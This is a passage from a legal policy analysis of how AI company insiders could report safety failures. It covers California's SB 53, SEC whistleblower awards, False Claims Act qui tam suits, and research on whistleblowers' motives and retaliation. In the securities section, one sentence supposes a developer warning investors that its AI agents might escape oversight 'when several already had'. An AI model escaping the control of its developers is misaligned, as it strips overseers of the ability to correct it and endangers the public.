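An employee cannot sue for a breach of Rule 21F-17, so enforcement depends on whether the SEC chooses to act. The penalties in the KBR and Monolith cases were also too small for anyone who reported the agreements to receive an award. SB 53's ban on silencing contracts protects fewer people, but a covered employee may be able to enforce it herself.

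### When a safety failure becomes a securities case

Securities law does not regulate product safety, but a skipped safety test matters to the SEC if the company misled investors about it and the truth would have been important to a reasonable investor. The SEC can also act against private companies. In 2018 it charged Theranos with raising more than $700 million through false claims about its blood-testing machines.

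Boeing is the closest parallel. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the company assured the public that the aircraft was safe, although it had already identified a safety problem with a flight-control system. A second crash five months later brought the death toll to 346. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the SEC's charges that it had misled investors. An insider who had supplied the evidence could have received $20 million to $60 million. But the SEC's case came almost four years after the first crash and concerned what Boeing had told investors, so it was left to aviation regulators to deal with the aircraft itself.

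AI developers make many public statements about safety, partly because SB 53 requires them to, and investors can read them. Once a developer is publicly traded, a false claim that it follows its safety framework could violate both SB 53 and securities law.

A developer would also have trouble arguing that investors don't care about safety testing. Anthropic's share registration papers warned that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed by advocacy groups against several developers. An investor who read that warning would presumably want to know whether the company runs its safety tests.

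But warnings also protect companies, because a developer that tells investors it sometimes releases models without outside testing has not deceived them. Warnings offer less protection when what they warn of has already happened. In 2018 Alphabet told investors that its list of risks had not materially changed, although it had discovered a flaw that exposed users' private data. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that shareholders could sue over the omission. A developer that warned investors its agents might escape, when several already had, would risk a similar lawsuit.

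Sarbanes-Oxley may reach a little further than the award programme because it also covers reports of mail and wire fraud. The Labor Department has said that this fraud need not involve shareholders, though courts have not always agreed. An employee who reports that her company lied to paying customers about its testing might therefore have a claim. The engineer who found that a chatbot told people with diabetes to stop taking insulin would still get no award and have no federal claim, unless the company had misled someone about it.

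### The same tip under SB 53

SB 53 offers no reward for information. Alder's researcher could report the missing tests to California's Attorney General, who could win a penalty, but she would receive none of it. The SEC's formula would not help her much, because the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million, which is SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes a dedicated AI office that would pay 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions, as the SEC does, and accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. Such an office would need larger fines to fund meaningful awards.

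An SEC whistleblower can also go from tip to payment without her employer learning who she is, though she loses that anonymity if she has to sue for retaliation. California's hotline and the developers' internal channels offer some confidentiality, but an employee who sues under section 1107.1 normally has to do so in her own name.

In both systems an official decides whether to pursue the company for what it did. Alder's researcher could not force the SEC to sue over the prospectus, or the Attorney General to sue over the tests. She would control only a lawsuit about her own dismissal. Both laws could protect her for the same report, since the SEC is a "federal authority" under section 1107.1. If she were a covered employee and wrote to the SEC that Alder had falsely claimed to follow its framework, SB 53 and Dodd-Frank could both apply. If she reported a catastrophic danger about which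 nobody had misled investors, only SB 53 would protect her.

An SEC case would address the safety failure more directly than her retaliation suit would. At trial, the jury would normally have to decide whether Alder's statement about outside testing was false, and so whether the tests took place. The jury in a retaliation case could leave that question open. But most SEC cases settle before trial. After paying to settle, Alder could satisfy the securities laws by correcting its prospectus and still release its next model untested, and only California's Attorney General could seek a penalty for that.

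## The False Claims Act model: suing in the government's name

If Alder had lied about the tests to get federal money, its researcher could sue the company herself under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government. She could sue while still working there, without waiting for the SEC or the Attorney General, and could often continue alone if the government declined to take part.

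Congress passed the False Claims Act during the Civil War to deal with dishonest defence contractors. In 1986 Senator Grassley, who now sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, led an effort to strengthen the older law by raising the rewards for private plaintiffs, called relators.

### From sealed complaint to payment

Suppose Alder has a $50 million contract to supply the Defense Department with AI models. Alder submits ten invoices, and the Department pays them. To win the contract, Alder stated in its bid that outside experts test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons.

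The researcher's lawyer files a complaint in federal court under seal, so that neither Alder nor the public can see it. He also gives the Justice Department a written disclosure of substantially all her important evidence. Under section 3730 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, the Department has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to join the case. Judges can extend that period for good cause, and some cases stay sealed for years. She may still be working at Alder during that time, unable to tell her colleagues about the suit. She has a reason to file quickly, because once someone files, no other private person can sue over the same facts.

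If the Justice Department joins the case, it takes charge. The employee remains a party, but the Department can settle over her objection if the judge finds the terms fair. If the Department declines to join, she can run the case herself. She would owe Alder's legal fees only if her claim was clearly frivolous or she brought it mainly to harass the company.

A company found liable owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026) gives the current penalty range as $14,308 to $28,619. Each of Alder's invoices would normally count as one claim, so the penalties would add at most $286,190. Penalties can be far larger when there are many small claims. In 2025 a judge ordered the drug company Janssen to pay about $1.6 billion over its marketing of two HIV drugs. About $1.28 billion of that was penalties, at $8,000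 for each of 159,574 claims.

The researcher receives 15 to 25 percent of the money if the Department joins and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. The company also pays her reasonable legal fees. A judge can reduce her share if she planned the fraud, and her share can't exceed 10 percent if the case rests mainly on public information.

To win, Alder's researcher would have to prove that the company's statement was false, so the court would have to decide whether the tests took place. She would have a good case. Birch's researcher would lose, because the tests she reported missing had taken place. These results for the two invented companies are the reverse of those under SB 53.

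Section 3730(h) of the Act also lets employees, contractors, and agents sue for retaliation. They can recover reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal fees. The plaintiff has three years to sue in federal court and need not complain to an agency first. But she must have been trying to stop a fraud on the government, so a complaint about safety may not be enough.

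In September 2020, Brook Jackson joined Ventavia, a company that operated three sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She soon told her supervisors that the sites were departing from the trial's rules, and about two weeks after she started, she took her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration. Ventavia fired her that day for not being a "good fit". A trial judge dismissed her retaliation claim because she had not adequately alleged that her reports were protected activity under the False Claims Act, or that Ventavia knew of any such activity. The Fifth Circuit agreed in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* (2026). An AI researcher who complained about a skipped test without mentioning the government contract could lose for the same reason. Under section 1107.1, a covered employee's complaint to her manager about the test would be enough.

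California has a similar law for fraud on state and local governments. Its False Claims Act also awards the government three times its losses, and it pays relators a larger share of the recovery, at 15 to 33 percent if the state joins and 25 to 50 percent if it does not. An employee could probably sue on the state's behalf if an AI developer lied about safety to win a contract like California State University's 2025 agreement to provide ChatGPT to hundreds of thousands of students.

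### What the suits recover

Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Qui tam cases accounted for $5.3 billion of the more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments that year. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts more than 780 qui tam suits filed in fiscal 2026 by April.

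The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* separate the cases that the government joined, or pursued in some other way, from those that it declined.

| Qui tam cases | Government joined or pursued | Government declined |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered, fiscal 2024 | $2.32 billion | $0.31 billion |
| Recovered, fiscal 2025 | $3.05 billion | $2.29 billion |
| Recovered, 1987 to 2025 | $53.1 billion | $7.9 billion |
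| Relators' awards, 1987 to 2025 | $8.6 billion | $1.4 billion |

Since 1987, about 87 percent of the money recovered in whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act has come from cases the government joined, although it declines to join most of them. The Justice Department may pick the strongest cases, or its investigators and lawyers may make the cases they join stronger. The totals can't be used to separate these explanations, but either way, a refusal to join is a bad sign for the whistleblower.

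The 2025 jump in recoveries from cases the government declined overstates what was collected. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* points out that the total includes the Janssen judgment, which the company had appealed and had not paid. Without it, the total would have been around $650 million. Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts the amount that depends on three verdicts under appeal at about $2.8 billion. Because the Department calculates awards on money it has collected, this probably also explains why relators' awards that year came to only about 6 percent of qui tam recoveries, which the National Law Review found curious.

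Still, a case the government declines to join can recover a very large sum. Michael Bawduniak, a former employee of the drug company Biogen, accused it of paying doctors to prescribe its drugs. The government declined to join, and he pursued the case for about ten years. Biogen settled for $900 million in 2022, and he received roughly $250 million. Under SB 53, a case like his would have ended when the Attorney General decided not to sue.

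The government can also end a case it initially declined to join. The Supreme Court held in *Polansky* (2023) that the Justice Department may join late to dismiss a suit, and that judges should refuse only in exceptional cases. Jackson also sued Pfizer, Ventavia and another contractor in the government's name, alleging that false trial data had led the government to buy the vaccine. The Justice Department at first left her to pursue the case, but later intervened to have it dismissed, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal.

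More dismissals are likely. Paul Perkins, who helped revise the Justice Department's guidelines before leaving for a law firm that defends companies, said in Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026) that prosecutors would use their power to dismiss cases "more aggressively". The new guidelines encourage them to step in and end cases they had declined to join, and let defendants request this. Grassley (2026) questioned the Department about its dismissals in an April letter. An administration that depended on a developer's models, or wanted to promote the industry, might dismiss a safety lawsuit even if its facts were strong.

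### When a lie about safety becomes a false claim

A safety failure can create liability under the False Claims Act only if a company lied about it, or misleadingly kept quiet, in a way that affected a government payment.

The leading case is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a teenager in Massachusetts, received counselling at a clinic under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. She died of a seizure after a bad reaction to medication the clinic had prescribed. Her parents learned that most of the people who had treated her were not properly licensed. They sued in the government's name, arguing that the clinic's bills were false because they implied that qualified staff had provided the care.

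The Supreme Court held that a company's bill to the government can be false even if it contains no outright lie. The company must have made specific representations about what it supplied, and its silence about breaking a rule must have made them misleading half-truths. The broken rule must also have been material to the government's decision to pay, a standard the Court called "demanding". A contract that labels a rule a condition of payment does not settle whether the rule is material, and if the government knew of the breach and paid anyway, that is strong evidence that the breach was not.

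Alder's researcher has a good case on the first point, because the company expressly promised outside tests in its bid, and courts generally treat invoices under a contract won by fraud as false. She would have more trouble proving that the tests mattered to the Defense Department. Emails in which officials asked about them would help her. If the Department learned of the missing tests and kept paying, Alder would argue that the tests had never mattered. She could answer that the Department kept paying because it couldn't easily replace the models, but a jury might not be persuaded.

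If Alder had published the promise in its framework but not repeated it to the Department, the employee's case would be weaker. A false framework violates SB 53 wherever the company sells its models, but under the False Claims Act she would have to connect the framework to the contract.

Alder must also have known that its statement was false, or recklessly disregarded the possibility. In *SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that this depends on what the company actually believed, even if its lawyers later find a reasonable interpretation that would excuse it. That could matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI called its own framework "ambiguous". If a company's staff believed that the framework required a safeguard, and the company told a government buyer that it had complied without using that safeguard, the ambiguity would not prove that it had acted innocently,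 though it could still help the company argue that its statement was true.

Cybersecurity cases are the closest precedent. Companies that handle sensitive government information often have to follow security rules and report on their own compliance, much as AI developers do under SB 53. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110 for its security controls. A consultant later put the score at minus 142, and the company did not correct its reported score for almost a year. It settled for $4.6 million in 2025. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million that year over claims that it had sold agencies machines with security weaknesses. The government argued that Illumina's bills were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. If courts accept that reasoning for AI, a relator would not need to wait until someone was hurt to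 sue over a skipped test.

Insiders started many of these cases. Crowell & Moring's *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags* describes a suit by two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team, which the university's research arm settled for $875,000 in 2025. The largest recent example, according to Smoak's *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (2026), is a whistleblower's case over security requirements in contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. JD Supra's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* counts fifteen resolved cases, nine of them from fiscal 2025. That is few compared with the thousands of suits over health care, so courts have had little opportunity to decide how the Act applies to a supplier's safety testing.

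AI companies are now large government suppliers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. NYU's *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (2025) reports that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal 2022 and 2023. It predicts qui tam suits over misrepresented capabilities. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) warns that both users and developers of AI face enforcement risk, and notes that the Act also applies to subcontractors.

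Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (November 2026) raised the question of whether a firm had exaggerated its ability to predict world events. The Act could cover that sort of misstatement, but no suit over it appears to be public. There also appears to be no public False Claims Act case accusing a frontier developer of lying about safety. New cases start under seal, so there may be some that are not yet public.

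A relator would get very little from some government deals. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their chatbots for $1. If a company won such a deal by lying about safety, triple damages would be $3, and a single false claim would add a penalty of at most $28,619. A relator with a 30 percent share would get about $8,600.

### A qui tam clause for SB 53

California could let insiders enforce SB 53 in the same way, whether or not the developer sells anything to a government. A clause might work like this:

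1. Anyone who learned of a breach through working for a large developer, including contractors and former staff, could sue over the safety duties that section 22757.15 already covers.
2. The relator would file under seal and give the Attorney General the evidence. He would have 120 days to join, decline, or ask a judge to dismiss the case for stated reasons.
3. If he declined, the relator could continue alone.
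4. The relator would receive the federal shares, 15 to 25 percent or 25 to 30 percent, plus legal fees.
5. The judge could order the company to do what it had promised, as well as pay the penalty.

Without the last item, a company might choose to pay rather than test. The clause would not require a loss to the government, the usual basis of a False Claims Act case, but California has allowed such suits before. PAGA suits need no such loss, and the California Supreme Court called them a type of qui tam action in *Iskanian* (2014). Another California law lets private people sue over fraud against insurance companies and share the proceeds.

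Without a government loss to triple, the reward would depend entirely on the penalty. SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, so a relator could receive at most $300,000 per violation. The table compares what Alder's researcher might receive under different rules. The False Claims Act rows leave out the small per-claim penalties, and the SEC row uses the $40 million settlement from the earlier example.

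| Rule | Alder pays | Her share | She receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stands | $1 million | None | Nothing |
| SB 53 with the SEC's formula | $1 million | None, because sanctions must exceed $1 million | Nothing |
| SB 53 with a qui tam clause, state joins | $1 million | 15 to 25% | $150,000 to $250,000 |
| SB 53 with a qui tam clause, state declines | $1 million | 25 to 30% | $250,000 to $300,000 |
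| SEC award, if Alder misled investors | $40 million | 10 to 30% | $4 million to $12 million |
| False Claims Act, models worth 10% less than the price, government joins | $15 million | 15 to 25% | $2.25 million to $3.75 million |
| False Claims Act, models worthless to the buyer, government joins | $150 million | 15 to 25% | $22.5 million to $37.5 million |

The engineer in the earlier example lost $1,875,000 in pay and shares, about as much as the equity Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. Even the largest SB 53 award would cover only 16 percent of her loss. New York's $3 million maximum for repeat violations would raise a 30 percent share to $900,000, still less than half of her loss.

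A 30 percent share would match her $1,875,000 loss if the penalty were $6.25 million. But she may not win, and a lawyer working for a percentage will want part of any award. Suppose she expects a 25 percent share, gives her lawyer 40 percent of it, and has an even chance of winning. The penalty would then have to be $1,875,000 ÷ (0.25 × 0.6 × 0.5), or $25 million. On the same assumptions, a case over the current $1 million penalty would bring her an average of $75,000.

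The figure falls if she has less to lose. It is $12.5 million if she thinks there is only an even chance that the company will fire her, and lower still if she expects to recover her lost pay in a retaliation suit, though the same-decision defence makes that uncertain. A former employee who has already sold her shares might be willing to sue for $75,000, so a qui tam clause could have some effect even without a higher penalty.

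A flat $25 million penalty would be 5 percent of revenue for a company that has just crossed the $500 million threshold, but a small expense for the largest developers. A percentage of revenue would be fairer. At the EU's 3 percent, a company at the threshold would face $15 million and one with $10 billion in revenue would face $300 million. The Legislature could cap the relator's award at, for example, $10 million to keep the reward from far exceeding the risk.

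It could instead keep the $1 million maximum and count more violations, perhaps one for each week that a model remained on sale without its promised tests. Twenty-five weeks would bring the total to $25 million. This approach needs careful drafting. A federal law on false patent markings once let anyone sue for up to $500 per offence and keep half. After a court ruled in 2009 that every mislabelled article was a separate offence, people filed hundreds of suits. A patent lawyer had already sued Solo Cup over more than 21 billion cup lids, for a theoretical penalty of over $10 trillion. He lost because the company had not meant to deceive anyone. Congress abolished that kind of suit in 2011.

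### Objections

Opponents would probably object first that rewards attract people who look for violations as a business, which software has made easier. Law360's *With Data and AI, Whistleblowers Set Off an FCA Tidal Wave* cites Justice Department figures showing that data miners, outsiders who search public records for signs of fraud, have filed nearly half of all qui tam suits since 2024. Limiting suits to people who worked for the developer would exclude data miners, but not an employee who expects to be laid off and searches the developer's safety framework for a broken promise. The Attorney General could seek dismissal of weak cases, but his office would have to spend time reading them.

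Another objection is that qui tam rewards discourage employees from telling their managers about violations. The first person to file takes the whole reward, and a company that hears about a missing test may run it before anyone sues. This is a serious safety problem because a sealed case could last two years while the untested model stayed on sale. The clause could require the employee to report through the company's anonymous channel first and wait 30 days, except in an emergency, and could use the date of that report to decide who filed first. A judge could reduce the penalty if the company ran the tests promptly, but cancelling it would let companies skip tests until somebody complained.

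The case would also expose more secrets than a retaliation suit, since the tests themselves would be in dispute. Evidence of how a model could help someone make a weapon is itself dangerous. Filing under seal would protect it at first, because only the court and the Attorney General, whose office already receives employees' reports under SB 53, would see the complaint. Later, a judge could keep the technical details sealed while publishing the finding on whether the company had followed its framework. Some risk would remain, since each side's lawyers and expert witnesses would need access to those details.

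Companies would probably challenge the clause as unconstitutional, as they have the federal Act. Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they had given Medicare false diagnosis codes to get more money. The government declined to join. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case, holding that a relator exercises so much government power that the Constitution requires the President to appoint her. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026 in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*. The judges reasoned that a relator holds no continuing office, because her role ends with her case, she receives at most a single payment, and nobody can replace her if she gives up.

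In *Zafirov*, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the qui tam provisions under the Appointments Clause but sent two other arguments back to the trial judge: that relators exercise executive power that belongs to the President alone, and that he has too little control over them. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that other challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits. The Supreme Court may be receptive to these challenges. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) reports that Justice Thomas saw "substantial arguments" against qui tam suits in his *Polansky* dissent, and that Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett agreed the question deserved attention.

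The opinion in *Zafirov* does not discuss state laws, and the constitutional clauses at issue concern the federal executive. Even if the Supreme Court struck down the federal qui tam provisions, California's False Claims Act and a qui tam clause in SB 53 should survive in state court. A company could make a similar argument under California's own constitution, but the California Supreme Court rejected a separation-of-powers challenge to PAGA in *Iskanian*.

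The hardest objection to answer is that developers write their own frameworks, so a company facing a $25 million penalty and suits from its own staff would have its lawyers remove every firm commitment they could. "Outside experts will test every model" might become "we will consider outside testing where appropriate", which a relator could not enforce. Larger rewards would therefore work best if the Legislature also set minimum tests that every framework had to include.

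## What the evidence says about insiders who speak up

The argument for a qui tam clause depends on the assumption that money brings insiders forward, and the argument for section 1107.1 depends on the assumption that protection does. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly in fraud cases, and have studied what happened to the people who reported.

### Do insiders find wrongdoing?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to find who exposed it first. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, which came before Sherron Watkins, the employee the press made famous as the whistleblower.

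Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, more than any other group. Journalists and regulators outside finance each exposed 13 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. The employees' true share may be higher, because some journalists may have had a secret source inside the company. The researchers could study only frauds that somebody discovered, so nobody knows how many frauds employees noticed and kept quiet about.

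Insiders also seem to strengthen the cases that officials bring. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared federal cases over false accounts with and without a whistleblower. According to CFO, a publication for finance executives, 22.5 percent of the 658 cases involved one. Where the company had to pay, the predicted average was $30.7 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without. Predicted prison sentences were 41.9 months with a whistleblower and 22.5 months without. The researchers urged caution about these figures because a few very large penalties skew the data. Insiders may also come forward mainly in the worst cases, although the comparison controlled for the factors that regulators say they weigh when setting penalties. Whistleblowers who spoke up only after an investigation had begun also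 made a difference.

Call and colleagues identified whistleblowers partly from 934 allegations in complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley. OSHA must pass these allegations to the SEC, so an employee who complains about her own dismissal also gives the SEC a lead. Under SB 53, if a dismissed researcher sues under section 1107.1, nobody has to send her complaint to the Attorney General. The Legislature could add that duty at almost no cost.

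### Does money bring them forward?

Health care companies earn much of their revenue from the government, so their employees can often sue under the False Claims Act and share the proceeds. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in all other industries. The gap remained after controlling for some of the many other differences between health care and other industries. The successful qui tam whistleblowers in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. Most such whistleblowers can expect far less, since the sample contained only large companies.

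*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) better isolates the effect of money. It covers more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012. During that period, three federal appeals courts issued decisions that made suing more rewarding, for example by increasing the penalties that whistleblowers could share in. Each decision bound only the trial courts in that appeals court's region, so the paper could compare those courts with the rest of the country before and after the decision.

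Whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more suits in the affected courts. The extra suits do not seem to have been meritless, because the Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average case and joined a slightly larger share of them, and more of them settled. Employees were no less likely to report inside the company first, which is some evidence against the objection that a qui tam clause would stop people from telling their managers about a skipped test.

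An increase of 6.9 percent is modest, but the appeals courts only improved an existing reward. The study doesn't show how many people would come forward if California created a reward where there is none. It also provides little evidence about how large a reward an AI engineer would need.

Rewards may prevent wrongdoing as well as expose it. Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* examines several successful whistleblower suits over Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. It estimates that the suits, which settled for $1.9 billion, saved the programme nearly $19 billion by deterring further fraud. One suit concerned fraudulent spine surgery, and patients' health improved modestly after doctors changed their practice. A suit over billing can therefore make people safer when the conduct being billed for is dangerous. Because the paper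 selected successful suits, the average suit probably deters much less.

### Does protection alone bring them forward?

The evidence for protection without a reward is weaker. Dyck and colleagues compared frauds exposed before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The share that auditors exposed rose from 6 to 24 percent, but the researchers found no evidence that the act's protection for employees had any effect. Their data ended in 2004, so the protection had little time to work.

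One possible reason is that employees who relied on the law almost always lost. Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* covers every decision in the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley claims. Employees had to complain to OSHA first and could then appeal to an administrative law judge, a Labor Department official who holds hearings. OSHA found for the employee in 13 of 361 cases, or 3.6 percent, and the judges did so in 6 of 93.

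Of the cases employees lost before a judge, 95 percent failed because the employee missed a deadline or the law did not cover the employer, the employee or the report, so the judge never considered why the company had punished them. When a judge did consider the employer's reasons, employees won 56 percent of the time, apparently five cases out of nine. When OSHA's investigators considered those reasons, they found for employees only 11 percent of the time, and Moberly thinks the agency misapplied a burden of proof meant to favour employees.

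Section 1107.1 has more conditions of this kind than Sarbanes-Oxley. If Sarbanes-Oxley cases are a guide, companies will focus on these conditions, and juries will seldom hear about motives.

Congress and the courts have since removed some of the obstacles that Moberly identified. The filing deadline doubled from 90 to 180 days, and the law now clearly covers employees of subsidiaries and private contractors. Employees still rarely win at OSHA. The table adds up OSHA's results for fiscal 2018 to 2023, the latest years in its published tables, under Sarbanes-Oxley and the two laws that protect employees who report safety problems in nuclear power and aviation.

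| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, 2018 to 2023 | 159 | 484 | 803 |
| OSHA found for the employee | 2 | 13 | 9 |
| Settled | 43 | 81 | 156 |
| Dismissed | 91 | 330 | 466 |
| Withdrawn, or moved to federal court | 23 | 60 | 172 |
| Employee wins as a share of wins and dismissals | 2.2% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| The same share in Moberly's figures, for about 2003 to 2005 | 2.9% | 9.8% | 3.6% |

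The win rate fell for all three laws. Easier rules may have attracted weaker claims, or employers may have learned to settle the stronger ones. The results look less bleak when settlements are included, since 28 percent of the nuclear complaints ended in a settlement or a finding for the employee, as did about a fifth of the complaints under the other two laws. But a settlement could be worth years of salary or only what the company would have spent on lawyers, and Moberly asked for the amounts but did not get them.

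These figures matter for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would have AI employees file complaints with the Labor Department first. If the Department is slow, they could move to federal court. Aviation employees lack that right, and it could prove more useful than the investigation itself. The Department has also proposed splitting its whistleblower work in fiscal 2027. According to JD Supra, claims outside the main workplace safety law would go to an office that also enforces civil rights rules.

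An employee who sues under SB 53 avoids the Labor Department, but employees often lose in court too. Moberly cites figures showing that plaintiffs in federal courts from 1979 to 2000 won 13 percent of the employment cases that reached a judgment, compared with 62 percent of contract and injury cases. Many stronger employment cases had probably settled before judgment.

Win rates alone can't show how well a law protects employees. If the law deters a company from retaliating, the employees it protects have no complaint to file, so they don't appear in the statistics. Moberly makes no claim about whether Sarbanes-Oxley increased whistleblowing or reduced retaliation, and his data could not answer that question.

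In fiscal 2023 OSHA opened only 13 cases from the whole nuclear power industry, where workers have had whistleblower protection for decades. It is therefore less surprising that no case under section 1107.1 has become public yet.

### What happens to people who report

Retaliation is common among the whistleblowers researchers can identify. In Dyck and colleagues' study, 82 percent of the named employees said that their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Dey and colleagues point out that this figure rests on only 17 people. In their much larger sample of False Claims Act suits, employees alleged retaliation in 79 percent of cases, and more than a third said that the company had fired them. Most also said that the company had ignored the problem they raised, and only 6 percent reported an internal investigation.

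All of these people had sued or become part of a public scandal. An employee whose manager welcomes the report and fixes the problem has no reason to do either, so retaliation is probably less common among all employees who report problems than in this group. The complaints also give only the employee's side.

Dey and colleagues found online career profiles for 89 of the whistleblowers. These people took about a year on average to find a new job, and for 52 percent it was at least as good as the old one. People who keep such a profile up to date may be doing better than those who don't. The researchers also used public records to compare each of up to 1,168 whistleblowers with a colleague of the same sex and similar age who had held a similar position. The whistleblowers' income was 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower up to ten years later, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. They were no more likely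 to divorce or go bankrupt.

The researchers measured each person's income by the typical income in their neighbourhood. Someone who lost half her salary but stayed in her house would seem to have lost nothing, so the true loss may be larger.

By one estimate, the expected reward for a False Claims Act whistleblower is about $140,000, which would cover more than 21 years of lost income at $6,500 a year. But that is an average over people who received a lot and people who received nothing, and an employee who sues only for retaliation cannot expect such a reward.

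In *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) studied 26 people involved in major fraud cases against drug companies. Half of them reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

### Evidence gathered with AI in mind

Beri and Baker, who proposed the dedicated AI whistleblower office, based their advice on 30 cases from 15 industries. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, so none involves a frontier AI safety law. For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews and news reports and filled in 58 fields, such as the whistleblower's age, motives and treatment. Where the sources were unclear, they gave a range,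 with the lower figure counting every unclear case as a "no" and the upper as a "yes".

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Some financial motive | 27% |
| Employer or others retaliated | 57 to 67% |
| Career suffered | 43 to 57% |
| Career benefited | 17 to 30% |
| Fear of retaliation was a deterrent | 43 to 83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent | 40 to 83% |
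| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The low figure for financial motives is weak evidence against rewards, because only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Beri and Baker do not use it to argue against them. They cite a 2023 review of experiments which found that payment makes people more likely to report, though the results are mixed on whether it weakens moral motives. They suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, unless the fines are very large, because these employees risk such lucrative careers.

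Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. Section 1107.1 would not protect those who went to the press.

The sample cannot support claims about what makes people speak up, since everyone in it did. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by noting what was known about colleagues who stayed silent, but the information was sparse. Their cases are also famous, so they probably overrepresent dramatic retaliation, which helps make a case famous. Anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to appear on such lists, so the 13 percent who sought anonymity are almost no guide to how many AI employees would use an anonymous channel. Two of those four people later lost their anonymity, which is a little worrying.

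There is little direct evidence from AI companies. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign document that urges developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. It reports that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One insider found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure. Another expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The campaigners had an interest in finding distrust, and a few interviews cannot show how common it is.

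That second worry is still plausible, and a retaliation lawsuit is a poor remedy for it. An employee who is no longer invited to important meetings, or whose next project is dull, may suffer real damage to her career. But she has little lost pay to recover, and her manager can nearly always give another reason for these decisions.

AIWI has designed a survey with Coventry University in England, inviting staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to say anonymously what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026. People with a grievance are more likely to answer, and because the survey collects no identifying data, the organisers must rely on trick questions and consistency checks to screen out people who don't work at these companies.

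A broader study, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), similarly reported that AI workers with safety concerns keep quiet for fear of damaging their reputations. AI workers are a much larger group than the staff of frontier developers, though, and someone who says nothing in a meeting may still write to her manager afterwards.

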